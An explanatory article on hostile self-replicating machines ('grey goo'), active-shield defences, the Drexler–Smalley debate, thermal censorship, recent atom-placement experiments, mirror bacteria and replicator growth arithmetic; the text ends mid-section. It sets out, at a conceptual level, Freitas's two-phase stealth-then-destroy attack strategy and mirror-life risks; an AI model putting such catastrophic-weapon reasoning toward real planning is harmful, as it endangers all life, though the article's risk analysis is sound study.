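# Limits on global ecophagy and active-shield defences against hostile self-replicating machines

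## What are hostile replicators, ecophagy and active shields?

A replicator is any machine or organism that copies itself using the materials and energy around it, and a hostile replicator is one that somebody has built or released to do damage. Ecophagy is the conversion of living matter into self-copying machines and waste. In the scenario popularly called "grey goo", tiny machines feed on plants, animals and soil to build more of themselves until little of the living world remains. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) suggested "global ecophagy" as the more proper term and made a first attempt to quantify it in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* ("biovorous" means feeding on living things). An active shield is a defence already in place that senses hostile replicators and acts against them automatically.

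Nobody has built either a machine that could consume the biosphere or a shield against one. The subject consists of an argument that took its present form in 1986 and some later physics.

### Copying and doubling

A replicator is anything that copies itself, including bacteria, horses and people. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out that humanity has always lived among replicators and mostly managed them well. The worry about artificial replicators starts with calculations of how fast they could multiply.

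Suppose one machine takes an hour to build a copy of itself, and every copy starts doing the same as soon as it is finished. There are two machines after one hour, four after two, 1,024 after ten, about a million after twenty and a little over a billion after thirty. If it takes a billion machines to use up all the usable material in a field, about 97 per cent of that material remains at hour 25 and half remains at hour 29. A farmer who notices only when a tenth of it has gone has a little over three hours before the rest is used up.

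Growth of this kind follows the formula N = N₀e^(t/τ), where N₀ is the starting number, t is the elapsed time and τ (tau) is the replication time. The doubling time is about 0.69τ, so the machine in the example has a τ of roughly 87 minutes. The formula holds only while nothing runs short. Real replicators run short of food, room, energy or a way to get rid of heat, and much of the dispute about ecophagy is about which shortage comes first and how soon.

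### Factories that copy themselves, and machines that live wild

The replicators in the grey goo story are products of molecular manufacturing, which would build objects by placing molecules at chosen positions. Ordinary industry moves atoms in bulk, by casting, cutting and etching. In *Engines Of Creation*, the 1986 book that gave rise to most of this debate, the engineer Eric Drexler cited the living cell as proof that finer control is possible. A cell's ribosomes are programmable molecular machines that read instructions copied from a gene and join amino acids in the order given, but they can build only proteins. Drexler proposed an "assembler" that would build with a far wider range of materials and could make the parts of another assembler. Molecular manufacturing remains a proposal as a general method.

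A machine that can copy itself may still be unable to survive outdoors. For example, a set of assemblers in a sealed vat might receive purified chemicals through a pipe, and power and instructions through a cable. However quickly it doubles its mass, it stops when someone closes the valve. A free-living replicator has to find and purify its own chemicals, collect its own energy and carry its own instructions.

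The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, listed five abilities that such a device would have to combine in one small package. It would have to move through the environment, shield itself from sunlight and stray chemicals, carry a full set of its own blueprints with a computer to read them, metabolize whatever it met into simple feedstock, and fabricate. Fabrication is the only one of these that a factory also needs, and the tiny fabricators inside a factory would be inert if somebody unplugged them.

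Engineers can widen this gap on purpose. Freitas and Merkle describe a "broadcast architecture", in which the machine carries no complete plan and waits for instructions from a transmitter, and a "vitamin architecture", in which it depends on an artificial ingredient not found in nature. Either would make replicators from a factory very unlikely to survive in the wild, but a designer who wants a free-living machine can leave both out.

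### From Dyson's lecture to Drexler's warning

The idea appeared in fiction before engineers took it up. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), a network of automatic factories that no one can switch off keeps stripping a war-damaged country of its minerals. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) was one of the first scientists to raise the danger, in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London. In the passage that Today in Science History reprints, he used "self-reproducing machinery" to mean an imitation of a living organism in non-living materials, with a computer program in place of DNA and a miniature factory in place of the proteins.

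Dyson imagined machines larger than specks of dust, starting with a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities and power stations, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He assumed that people would keep control of the programs, and he expected the technology to lift economic constraints from rich and poor nations alike. But he said that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". The threat in his lecture comes from people who misjudge what they are doing with very fast-growing machinery that remains under their control.

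Drexler's warning came fourteen years later, in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", and concerned microscopic replicators that compete directly with life. He reasoned that assemblers could make everything living things make with their ribosomes and much else, so replicators based on assemblers could do whatever living things do, and more. He thought early replicators could beat the most advanced organisms for the same reason that the first transistor computers beat the best vacuum-tube computers: they would be built with a better device. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than 1980s solar cells might crowd out real vegetation and leave nothing edible. Artificial "bacteria", tough and able to digest anything, might blow about like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He added that such replicators could easily be too small, tough and fast to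 stop, "at least if we made no preparation".

People in the field were already calling this the "gray goo problem". Drexler said the replicators need not be grey or gooey, but he thought the name was useful because it made clear that they could outcompete living things and still be worth less than crabgrass.

Drexler's argument doesn't establish that better parts would let a replicator succeed in the open. Transistor computers won out with people supplying their electricity and repairs. A replicator in a forest would have to find its own energy, digest a mixture of materials and shed its own heat. Drexler gave no figures for any of this, and no calculation to support his "matter of days".

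### The active shield

Drexler proposed a defence near the end of the same chapter. He argued that a dangerous replicator will be much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". The defence would also need assembler-built parts, so nobody could build it until dangerous replicators had become possible. The world would be exposed to them until the defence was ready.

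To get through that period, he proposed delaying tactics. Whoever developed assemblers first could confine them to sealed laboratories, give the public only limited assemblers that make approved goods, and destroy the records of how the first assemblers were developed. He expected these tactics to work only for a time, because others would eventually develop assemblers on their own. A wall can keep out small replicators, but he thought that no fixed wall would withstand "large-scale, organized malice".

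Drexler therefore proposed a mobile defence, the active shield, which he first described as tiny machines that behave somewhat like white blood cells and fight dangerous replicators of every sort. He saw that a shield would be harder to engineer than something like a bridge, because it has to cope with anything an intelligent opponent can design, not just weather and careless drivers. He wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to pit attackers against defenders repeatedly inside sealed laboratories, and then to test the best shields in Earth-like surroundings in space.

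Drexler's main evidence that an active shield could work was biological. After a billion years of conflict, cells still hold off viruses and animals still hold off bacteria, so molecular machines can evidently defend against molecular replicators. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge and stockpiles. He granted that failures have been common too, but they weaken his argument more than he allowed. A species can survive immune failure in a million animals, but there is only one biosphere, so a shield that works as well as an immune system may not work well enough.

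His case also rests on the political assumption that one power will dominate, and it is much weaker without that assumption. Drexler admitted that nobody could predict with much confidence who would win an unlimited arms race between two powers that both had replicating assemblers. He expected no such race, because the first power to develop assemblers would gain an overwhelming lead and probably use it to stop others from catching up. The shield would then face only what an attacker could gather secretly inside protected territory, not "the resources of half a continent".

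In the next chapter, on strategy, he extended the term to any automated or semi-automated system "designed to protect without threatening". His example was an orbiting defence that would fire on any mass launch of missiles, whichever side had launched them. He also explained that equal strength is no substitute for a shield, because when two evenly matched gunmen have their weapons drawn, whoever shoots first removes the danger to himself.

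He and his co-authors later sounded less sure. In *Unbounding the Future*, they advised readers to assume that someone will eventually escape all regulation and use molecular manufacturing to build new weapons. They called protective systems by far the greatest challenge in the book, and said the main purpose of regulation was to buy time to build those systems.

### Joy's essay and Freitas's reply

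The argument reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy (2000) that warned of grey goo alongside engineered plagues and runaway robots. Joy was a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that self-replication amplifies all three dangers, because a single replicator can become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Joy feared that the new technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

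Joy thought Drexler's safeguards were naive. He warned that a shield could develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was built to protect. He concluded that the only realistic course was "relinquishment", a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His urgency came partly from his belief that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020.

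Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, dated his paper the same month. He cited Joy's essay as his prompt and observed that no one had yet systematically assessed the risk. He examined what physics allows and concluded that waste heat would slow ecophagy or reveal it, and that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a defence. He therefore wanted surveillance, research on countermeasures and a moratorium confined to free-foraging artificial replicators, whereas Joy wanted to give up the research.

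### Accident and attack

Joy quoted Drexler's grey goo passage at length and then added, in his own words, that such an end could come from "a simple laboratory accident". Freitas's paper prints Joy's sentence straight after the Drexler quotation, without Joy's name, so a reader can easily take it for Drexler's view.

Drexler wrote in 1986 that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers", but he thought accidents were the easier part of the problem. Designers could give replicators counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, or make them dependent on conditions found only in a laboratory. They could also protect the instructions against mutation, and the machines would have little capacity to evolve because most computer programs fail when altered at random. Drexler called theft and abuse "a different and greater problem" because they involve intelligent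 opponents.

Freitas reached the same conclusion. He wrote that a machine able to consume the whole biosphere would demand "exquisite attention to numerous complex specifications", and judged it highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. It would take long and purposeful effort, or deliberate experiments in breeding general-purpose artificial life, though such experiments might produce a dangerous replicator unintentionally. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went further and saw "absolutely no risk" of accidental grey goo from molecular manufacturing. That is reasonable for plugged-in factories, but too strong as a claim about everything anyone might try.

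*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a news release about a paper Drexler wrote with Chris Phoenix, reports that he still held that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, but said that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". In a passage of the 2004 paper that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler and Phoenix also argue against worrying about deliberate replicator attacks, because such machines would be very hard to build, people would have little incentive to try, and other weapons would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding.

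This makes a replicator attack less likely but no less destructive. Drexler wrote in 1986 that nuclear devastation requires masses of exotic hardware, while replicators could in principle destroy all life from "a single speck made of ordinary elements", a feature that most weapons also lack. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military value in grey goo, but it did see a use for it in blackmail.

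Blackmail is a form of negotiation, so it can fail. If nobody can contain a deliberate replicator attack, a single failed negotiation between states or other agents capable of launching such an attack could have irreversible consequences.

A designed attack would also differ from the runaway accident of the popular story. Freitas reasoned that an attacker bent on destruction doesn't need to turn the whole biosphere into machines, and he thought the best strategy has two phases. In the build phase, the replicators spread and multiply as stealthily as they can, up to some critical number. In the destroy phase, they stop copying themselves and only do damage. He called the attacking machines "badbots" and the defending ones "goodbots", and he judged that the goodbots lose most of their natural advantages once the destroy phase begins. They would do best to find the badbots during the build phase,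 which requires extensive surveillance before there is any sign of an attack.

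## Could such machines be built at all?

Such an attack requires a machine that can live on whatever it finds and copy itself without help. Bacteria come close to this. Some replicate in 15 to 20 minutes under good conditions, and a single cell can combine all five abilities a free-living replicator needs. In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, Umbrello and Baum (2018) follow Drexler in treating the ribosome as a proof of principle, though they grant that an artificial version may not be feasible.

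Known physics doesn't forbid an artificial version either. The designs in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) break no known physical law. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology concluded that grey goo systems "do not appear to be ruled out by the laws of physics", in a passage that Freitas (2006) reprints in *Molecular Manufacturing*.

Bacteria are a weaker precedent for such machines than they seem, because they grow at top speed only with plenty of the right food, and no species can eat everything. Drexler's omnivorous replicator would have to digest wood, skin and leaf litter, and in billions of years no organism has evolved that can turn all of these into more of itself within days. But evolution has only produced organisms that rely on proteins and similar molecules in water. Much therefore depends on whether a machine could do reliable chemistry with materials that life doesn't use,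 such as diamond.

### Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of Drexler's idea was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In 2001 he wrote that "self-replicating, mechanical nanobots are simply not possible in our world" (quoted by Freitas and Merkle). He reasoned that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction site. The fingers would be made of atoms themselves, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

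*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no "fingers" for gripping individual atoms. They would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot, and the atoms inside it would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. He said that enzymes and ribosomes need no fingers either.

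Smalley focused on the comparison with enzymes. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, a silicon crystal or anything else that cells can't make. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how a nanobot would detect and correct its own errors.

Drexler answered that conveyors and mechanical arms would replace the solvents and random motion of ordinary chemistry, and that keeping reactive molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most side reactions. He expected such a system to perform millions of steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches its bits. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would pick another reaction or another product. Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes an unwanted reaction.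 He had seen no convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably amounted to more than "a very, very short list".

Smalley and Drexler were partly arguing about different machines. Smalley was attacking a self-replicating nanobot, while Drexler was by then defending a desktop factory, which he said would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". His remedies for errors and breakdowns were computers and redundant parts, which take up room. Even if he was right on every point, he had shown that a factory could work, not that a machine the size of a dust speck could do the same job outdoors.

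Smalley's case also had a gap. As Freitas and Merkle point out, his "fingers" objections concern mechanosynthesis (making chemical bonds by mechanical positioning), not self-replication, and bacteria replicate without mechanosynthesis.

### Thermal censorship

Freitas himself later suggested that microscopic diamond replicators might never work outdoors because of what he called "thermal censorship". *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* starts from his quantum-chemistry calculations of the reactions that would build diamond. These reactions seemed extremely reliable at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, but at about 300 K, or room temperature, several critical steps appeared to have competing pathways that led to the wrong structure.

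A misplaced atom would matter because later atoms are placed on top of it. Rigid bearings and gears need almost every atom in its place, and an atom that bonds wrongly may be impossible to remove. A finished machine can carry spares in case parts break, but spares don't fix a half-built copy. A factory could check every step and run many production lines side by side. Freitas argued that a microscopic replicator has no room for either, so enough errors would stop it partway through making its copy.

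To see how strict this requirement is, suppose that a copy takes a million steps, that each step goes wrong with probability p, and that any error ruins the copy. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − p)^1,000,000, or about e^(−1,000,000p). Suppose also that the first ruined copy jams the parent permanently. The parent then averages more than one working copy only if each attempt has a better than even chance of success. That requires p to be below about 0.0000007, or one error in 1.4 million steps.

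A parent can tolerate a higher error rate if it can discard a ruined copy and start again. If it can make a hundred attempts before it wears out, one error in about 220,000 steps is low enough. The table assumes that the parent detects each error immediately and that a build without errors takes an hour.

| Error rate per step | Chance of a perfect copy | Average time per working copy |
|---|---|---|
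| 1 in 10 million | 90% | about 1 hour |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1.7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | about 3 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | far longer than the age of the universe |

A hundredfold or so increase in the error rate is therefore enough to take replication from easy to hopeless, and a change in temperature can easily cause an increase that large. In a simple model, the chance that a reaction takes a wrong pathway is e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the extra energy that the wrong pathway needs, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If ΔE is 0.2 electronvolts, the reaction goes wrong about once in four trillion steps at 80 K and about once in 2,300 steps at 300 K.

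The same formula also shows why censorship isn't inevitable. For an error rate of one in 1.4 million steps at 300 K, the wrong pathway must require about 0.37 electronvolts more energy than the right one. A machine with a hundred million steps needs an error rate a hundred times lower, but this raises the required gap only to about 0.49 electronvolts, which is small compared with the several electronvolts in a carbon bond. A designer who found a full set of reactions with gaps of that size would escape the censorship, though a single unavoidable reaction with too small a gap would be enough to impose it.

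Freitas asked for $30,000 to study whether such machines could be built. In *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (January 2008), the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, announced that it would raise money for the study and described his evidence as preliminary. The study seems never to have appeared. *Publications of Robert A. Freitas Jr*, which includes work as late as 2024, lists nothing under the study's name. The closest entries are a 2008 paper on a minimal set of tools for building diamond and a 2011 paper on how such tools can deform.

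An earlier result was more favourable. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface* reports a 2006 simulation, by a team that included Freitas, in which a germanium-based tool successfully placed a pair of carbon atoms on diamond at 80 K and 300 K. This shows that room temperature doesn't spoil every reaction, but not that the tool would fail less than once in a million uses or that the other reactions in a full set would work as well.

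Many of the dangers would remain even if censorship were firmly established. Freitas noted that a desktop factory could refrigerate the small region where the atomic work happens and then assemble the larger parts at room temperature. Someone could use such a factory to make weapons that don't copy themselves. The argument about cramped space is also weaker for larger replicators, which might have room for their own refrigeration.

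Thermal censorship applies only to diamond and similarly rigid designs. Living cells replicate at room temperature because they proofread their DNA as they copy it, repair much of the damage and tolerate many faulty proteins. An artificial machine that worked the same way would not be subject to thermal censorship, but it would lose some of the toughness that made Drexler's replicators so alarming.

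### Building with atoms in 2025 and 2026

The argument about mechanosynthesis long rested on calculation. That has begun to change, largely through the work of CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors of its papers.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and uses a tiny electric current to map the atoms. In an inverted version, tall molecules stand on the flat surface and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule can image the chip and can also add atoms to it or remove them. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reports using one of these molecules to pull a single hydrogen atom from a chosen spot.

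By May 2026 the company could place carbon atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, worked at 4 K on hydrogen-coated silicon. They removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site. Then they moved the chip towards a tool molecule 50 trillionths of a metre at a time, taking an image after each step, until a pair of carbon atoms moved from the molecule to the silicon. They placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, and they added second pairs to existing ones to make four-carbon chains that nobody had reported before.

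Their longest demonstration ended with two of these chains side by side. Its four kinds of step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without an error. Even the most reliable kind of step fails about 40,000 times too often for the million-step replicator.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the design of the tool matters. On bare silicon, a tool containing a germanium atom donated carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent. The team then made a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium. It succeeded in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, though a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The longest structures took about ten removals.

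Smalley was partly right. These reactions happen in a vacuum, without water or enzymes, and the better ones give the intended product nearly every time, so he was wrong to think that mechanical positioning would usually produce something else. But very few reactions have been proven so far, and a person or a program has to check an image after every small movement, which is far too slow for Drexler's millions of steps a second. The results at 77 K fit Freitas's view that cold mechanosynthesis can be reliable, although they are for silicon, not diamond. Neither experiment tested room temperature, so thermal censorship remains an open question.

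Nothing in this work copies itself, either. The apparatus needs an ultra-high vacuum and deep cold, and chemists must first make the tool molecules by ordinary methods. A mechanosynthesis patent application, *US20150355228A1* (2015), stated that no published set of tools could build itself or offered reactions of known reliability at particular temperatures. The recent experiments have supplied some reliability figures for a few reactions, but they haven't produced tools that can make more tools.

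### What AI has changed

AI has so far made the most difference to the skilled labour. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026), from a microscopy group at the University of Nottingham, ask in their review *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* how close AI could bring the field to Drexler's nanofactory. They point out that automatic assembly came before modern AI, as other groups had built atomic structures automatically about a decade earlier, one of them with many thousands of steps. The newer programs learn from experience how to move the tip. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), for example, describes a system that learned to push carbon monoxide molecules across copper and built an extended artificial lattice from them.

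The tip is a persistent problem because its exact shape is invisible and can change whenever it touches the surface. In their own experiments with copper, Alonso Perez and colleagues rarely managed to drop single atoms reliably, one after another. Experts can spend hours getting a tip to work.

Language models can now restore the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope in favourable conditions. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), Cheng, Xu and colleagues trained AI agents much as they would train an apprentice, then left them alone with a deliberately spoiled tip. One agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a working tip in 71 minutes. Another, running Claude Opus 5, took 116 minutes with a different tip and a jammed positioning motor, which was mentioned in its prompt. A smaller model failed under the same conditions.

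The agent had more trouble with hidden faults. When the researchers secretly bent a tip, the agent detected a problem but never found the cause, and eventually gave up. A human operator who took over couldn't get the tip working properly either. When the motor first jammed and nobody told the agent, it guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and ordered longer moves, but 6,000 motor steps shifted the tip only about 6.5 billionths of a metre.

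Better automation will let laboratories try more reactions and collect the long runs of data that error rates of one in a million require, which could bring molecular manufacturing closer without any single dramatic invention. But an agent that runs a large microscope is still far from a control system that fits inside a microscopic machine, and laboratories still place atoms one small group at a time.

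### Mirror bacteria

The replicator that worries scientists most today is the mirror bacterium, an organism that only people could make. Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and nature almost always uses just one: left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), states that nobody has reported a reproducing mirror organism and that evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse every such molecule at once.

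A mirror bacterium would avoid most of the objections to grey goo. It would work in water at ordinary temperatures and use the same kind of machinery that living cells already use to copy themselves. Smalley conceded that a water-based nanobot could do precise chemistry but expected it to have many vulnerabilities, and the danger of a mirror bacterium is that it might lack some important ones.

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. Mirror bacteria, whose molecules have reversed shapes, might escape both. WHO warns that they could then infect much of the multicellular life on Earth, and might also spread through soil or water like an invasive species. Most antibiotics also depend on molecular handedness, so only a few existing ones would work. New drugs and vaccines might protect people,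 but protecting every vulnerable species would probably be impossible. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, said in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* that widespread mirror bacteria could lead to "widespread extinctions". Unlike grey goo, the bacteria could cause such a disaster without turning the whole living world into copies of themselves.

The warnings about mirror life are inferred from how natural bacteria and their enemies interact, and nobody can test them fully without making the organism they are meant to prevent. WHO describes catastrophic harm as plausible but not certain, and says the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that this ability was growing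 because laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. Researchers are still trying to build even an ordinary cell from scratch.

There is wide agreement against creating mirror bacteria themselves. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that in December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to creating them and published a 299-page technical report on the risks. According to ECOticias, nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 saying that nobody should create mirror life unless future work convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

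The argument now is mostly about where research should stop. Individual mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and WHO doesn't regard them as a concern. Some scientists would rule out making a mirror ribosome, because it could be a key step towards a whole mirror organism. Others have yet to agree which of the earlier technologies, if any, should be off limits. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that scientists and security experts define those boundaries before the technology exists.

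The measures taken so far rely on voluntary restraint and control over funding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told their grant-holders to avoid enabling it. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, has only added the subject to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It says regulating the key enabling technologies needs more discussion first.

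## How fast could replicators multiply and spread, leaving heat aside?

Suppose someone released a free-living replicator that could digest anything alive. Freitas calculated how long its descendants would take to turn the carbon in living things into more machines if nothing held them back. Using his preferred figures, he got about two hours, though he went on to argue that waste heat rules out anything like that speed. The estimate depends heavily on the replication time, which nobody can measure because no such machine exists, and hardly at all on the amount of carbon available.

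### The growth equation

Freitas applied the exponential growth formula to the machines' total mass rather than their number: M = M₀e^(t/τ). Solving for time gives t = τ ln(M/M₀). He set the first machine's mass M₀ at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and τ at 100 seconds. He took the final mass M to be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, roughly the mass of carbon in all living things, because he expected the machines to consist largely of carbon. The ratio M/M₀ is then about 7 × 10³² and its natural logarithm is 75.6, so t is about 7,600 seconds.

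Nearly all of the destruction would come at the end. An hour before the finish, all the replicators on Earth would together weigh about 280 grams.

Growing by a factor of e in each τ takes an unusual kind of machine, one whose parts start work as soon as they are built. If a copy starts work only when it is complete, one machine becomes two in each cycle. Freitas and Merkle show that if the first half of the copy starts work as soon as it is ready, the cycle ends with the equivalent of 2.25 machines. With quarters the figure is 2.44, and with ever smaller parts it approaches e, or about 2.718. A factory can do something like this by running each new lathe before the rest of the workshop is ready. Freitas thought it would usually be simpler for a replicator to finish the copy before putting it to work. The mass then grows as 2^(t/τ), and the two hours become three.

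His equation also leaves out machines that break, run out of resources or get buried. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* gives a more general growth factor for large populations, e^((g−δ)t), where each replicator makes copies at rate g and disappears at rate δ. If a machine makes a copy every 100 seconds but lasts 200 seconds on average, the net growth rate halves and the two hours become four. If it lasts less than 100 seconds on average, the population dies out.

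Bacteria show how little the equation alone can predict. A typical bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg. At the top speed of the fastest kinds, its descendants would reach the same 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg after a hundred doublings, in less than a day and a half. Bacteria have not consumed the forests because they never find the conditions for that speed everywhere they land. The two-hour figure assumes a machine that finds the conditions for its top speed wherever it lands.

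### Where the 100 seconds comes from

The mass and the replication time are both based on a sketch of an assembler by Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. He started with Drexler's design for a robot arm of about 4 million atoms, doubled it to allow for supports, and gave the machine two arms, which makes 16 million atoms. A mechanical computer about as powerful as the Intel 4004, a primitive microprocessor, added 70 million more, for a total of about 86 million. The complete machine would fit in a cube 88 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. His paper on ecophagy gives 70 million atoms for the whole machine, apparently the figure for the computer alone, but the mass he used there is correct for 86 million.

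Dividing the number of atoms in a replicator by the number its arm can place each second gives an estimate of its replication time. Drexler's arm would make about a million placements a second, so at one atom per placement, a machine of roughly a hundred million atoms would take about 100 seconds to copy itself.

This is a best case. The computer in the sketch performs only about 25,000 operations a second, so if each placement needed even one operation, a copy would take nearly an hour. Instructions on a tape could drive the arms directly, but the machine has room for only about 40 kilobytes of tape, and Freitas warned that a full description of the machine might need considerably more. The sketch also omits the power supply and any parts for digesting food or moving about.

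Living cells suggest that all this equipment takes up room. Freitas and Merkle report that a panel of biologists put the smallest free-living cell at about 250 nanometres across, roughly twelve times the volume of the machine in the sketch. Extra bulk slows growth mainly by lengthening τ. If a working replicator needed a hundred times as many atoms but still had only two arms, τ would be about 10,000 seconds, and converting the living world would take eight days.

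Other designs give very different replication times. Freitas and Merkle reprint a 1986 calculation in which Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms, raised the total to a billion as a safety margin, and got a replication time of 1,000 seconds. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall estimated the replication times of two extreme designs by dividing the number of operations needed to make a copy by the number the machine completes each second. His simple replicator is a single arm of about 10 million atoms that follows broadcast instructions. It takes 10,000 small steps to place each atom, so it needs about 28 hours to copy itself. His complex replicator is a miniature factory with about a hundred specialised assembly lines that could copy itself in two milliseconds.

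These two estimates differ by a factor of 50 million. According to the growth equation, the two-millisecond factory would convert the living world in about a fifth of a second, which is absurd. Hall was describing factories supplied with prepared materials, and he expected that much faster ones would fail because materials, energy and instructions couldn't arrive quickly enough. A machine that has to take a leaf apart before it can use the carbon would run into that problem at a much lower speed.

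Biology offers a rough check on these designs. Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and found that it rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. Extending their trend line to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg gives a replication time of about 640 seconds. They thought machines might well replicate ten or a hundred times faster than living things of the same size. But the assembler they designed, with 204 million atoms, would take more than a week to make each copy, at least a thousand times slower than the trend. It also isn't free-living, since it needs purified acetylene and receives its power and instructions as pressure pulses.

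The table applies the growth equation to several replication times. Every row starts with a machine of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and ends with 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg.

| Basis for the replication time | τ | Time if parts work at once | Time if only complete machines work |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 million atoms, arms at 1 metre a second | 1 second | 76 seconds | 109 seconds |
| About 100 million atoms, arms at 1 centimetre a second | 100 seconds | 2.1 hours | 3.0 hours |
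| Trend for living things of the same mass | 640 seconds | 13 hours | 19 hours |
| A billion atoms at a million atoms a second | 1,000 seconds | 21 hours | 30 hours |
| One slow arm, 10,000 steps per atom | 100,000 seconds | 88 days | 126 days |

The 76 seconds in the first row come from Freitas's paper, but he didn't defend the figure. Arms moving a hundred times faster would waste far more energy and run much hotter, and heat makes precise work unreliable. In his example, a tiny force sensor measures wrongly 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 K, 3 per cent at 500 K and 16 per cent at 1,000 K. He called a τ of one second "probably unachievable". The machines would also have little time to travel. At 10 metres a second, a machine covers 760 metres in 76 seconds, so the attackers would need nearly a billion evenly spaced starting points.

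### How much there is to eat

Freitas estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon. The standard estimate is now half that, about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg, though it could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. It comes from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which drew on hundreds of studies.

Halving the food reduces the logarithm in the growth equation by ln 2, or 0.69. With a τ of 100 seconds, the machines finish 69 seconds sooner, after about 7,500 seconds. The remaining uncertainty in the census could shift that time by another 53 seconds either way. According to Bar-On and colleagues, about 70 per cent of plant matter is stems and trunks, and about 90 per cent of bacterial matter lies deep underground. If the machines could consume only leaves, roots, fungi and the bacteria nearer the surface, they would finish only about two minutes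 earlier still.

According to the census, the land holds about 470 billion tonnes of living carbon and the sea about 6 billion, or about 1 per cent of the total. Freitas put the sea's share even lower, at 0.02 per cent. On either estimate, replicators that started on one continent would have very little living matter to consume while crossing the sea to the next.

### Reaching the food

Exponential growth also requires every machine to have food within reach. Machines in the middle of a patch they have already eaten can't copy themselves, so only those near the edge add to the total.

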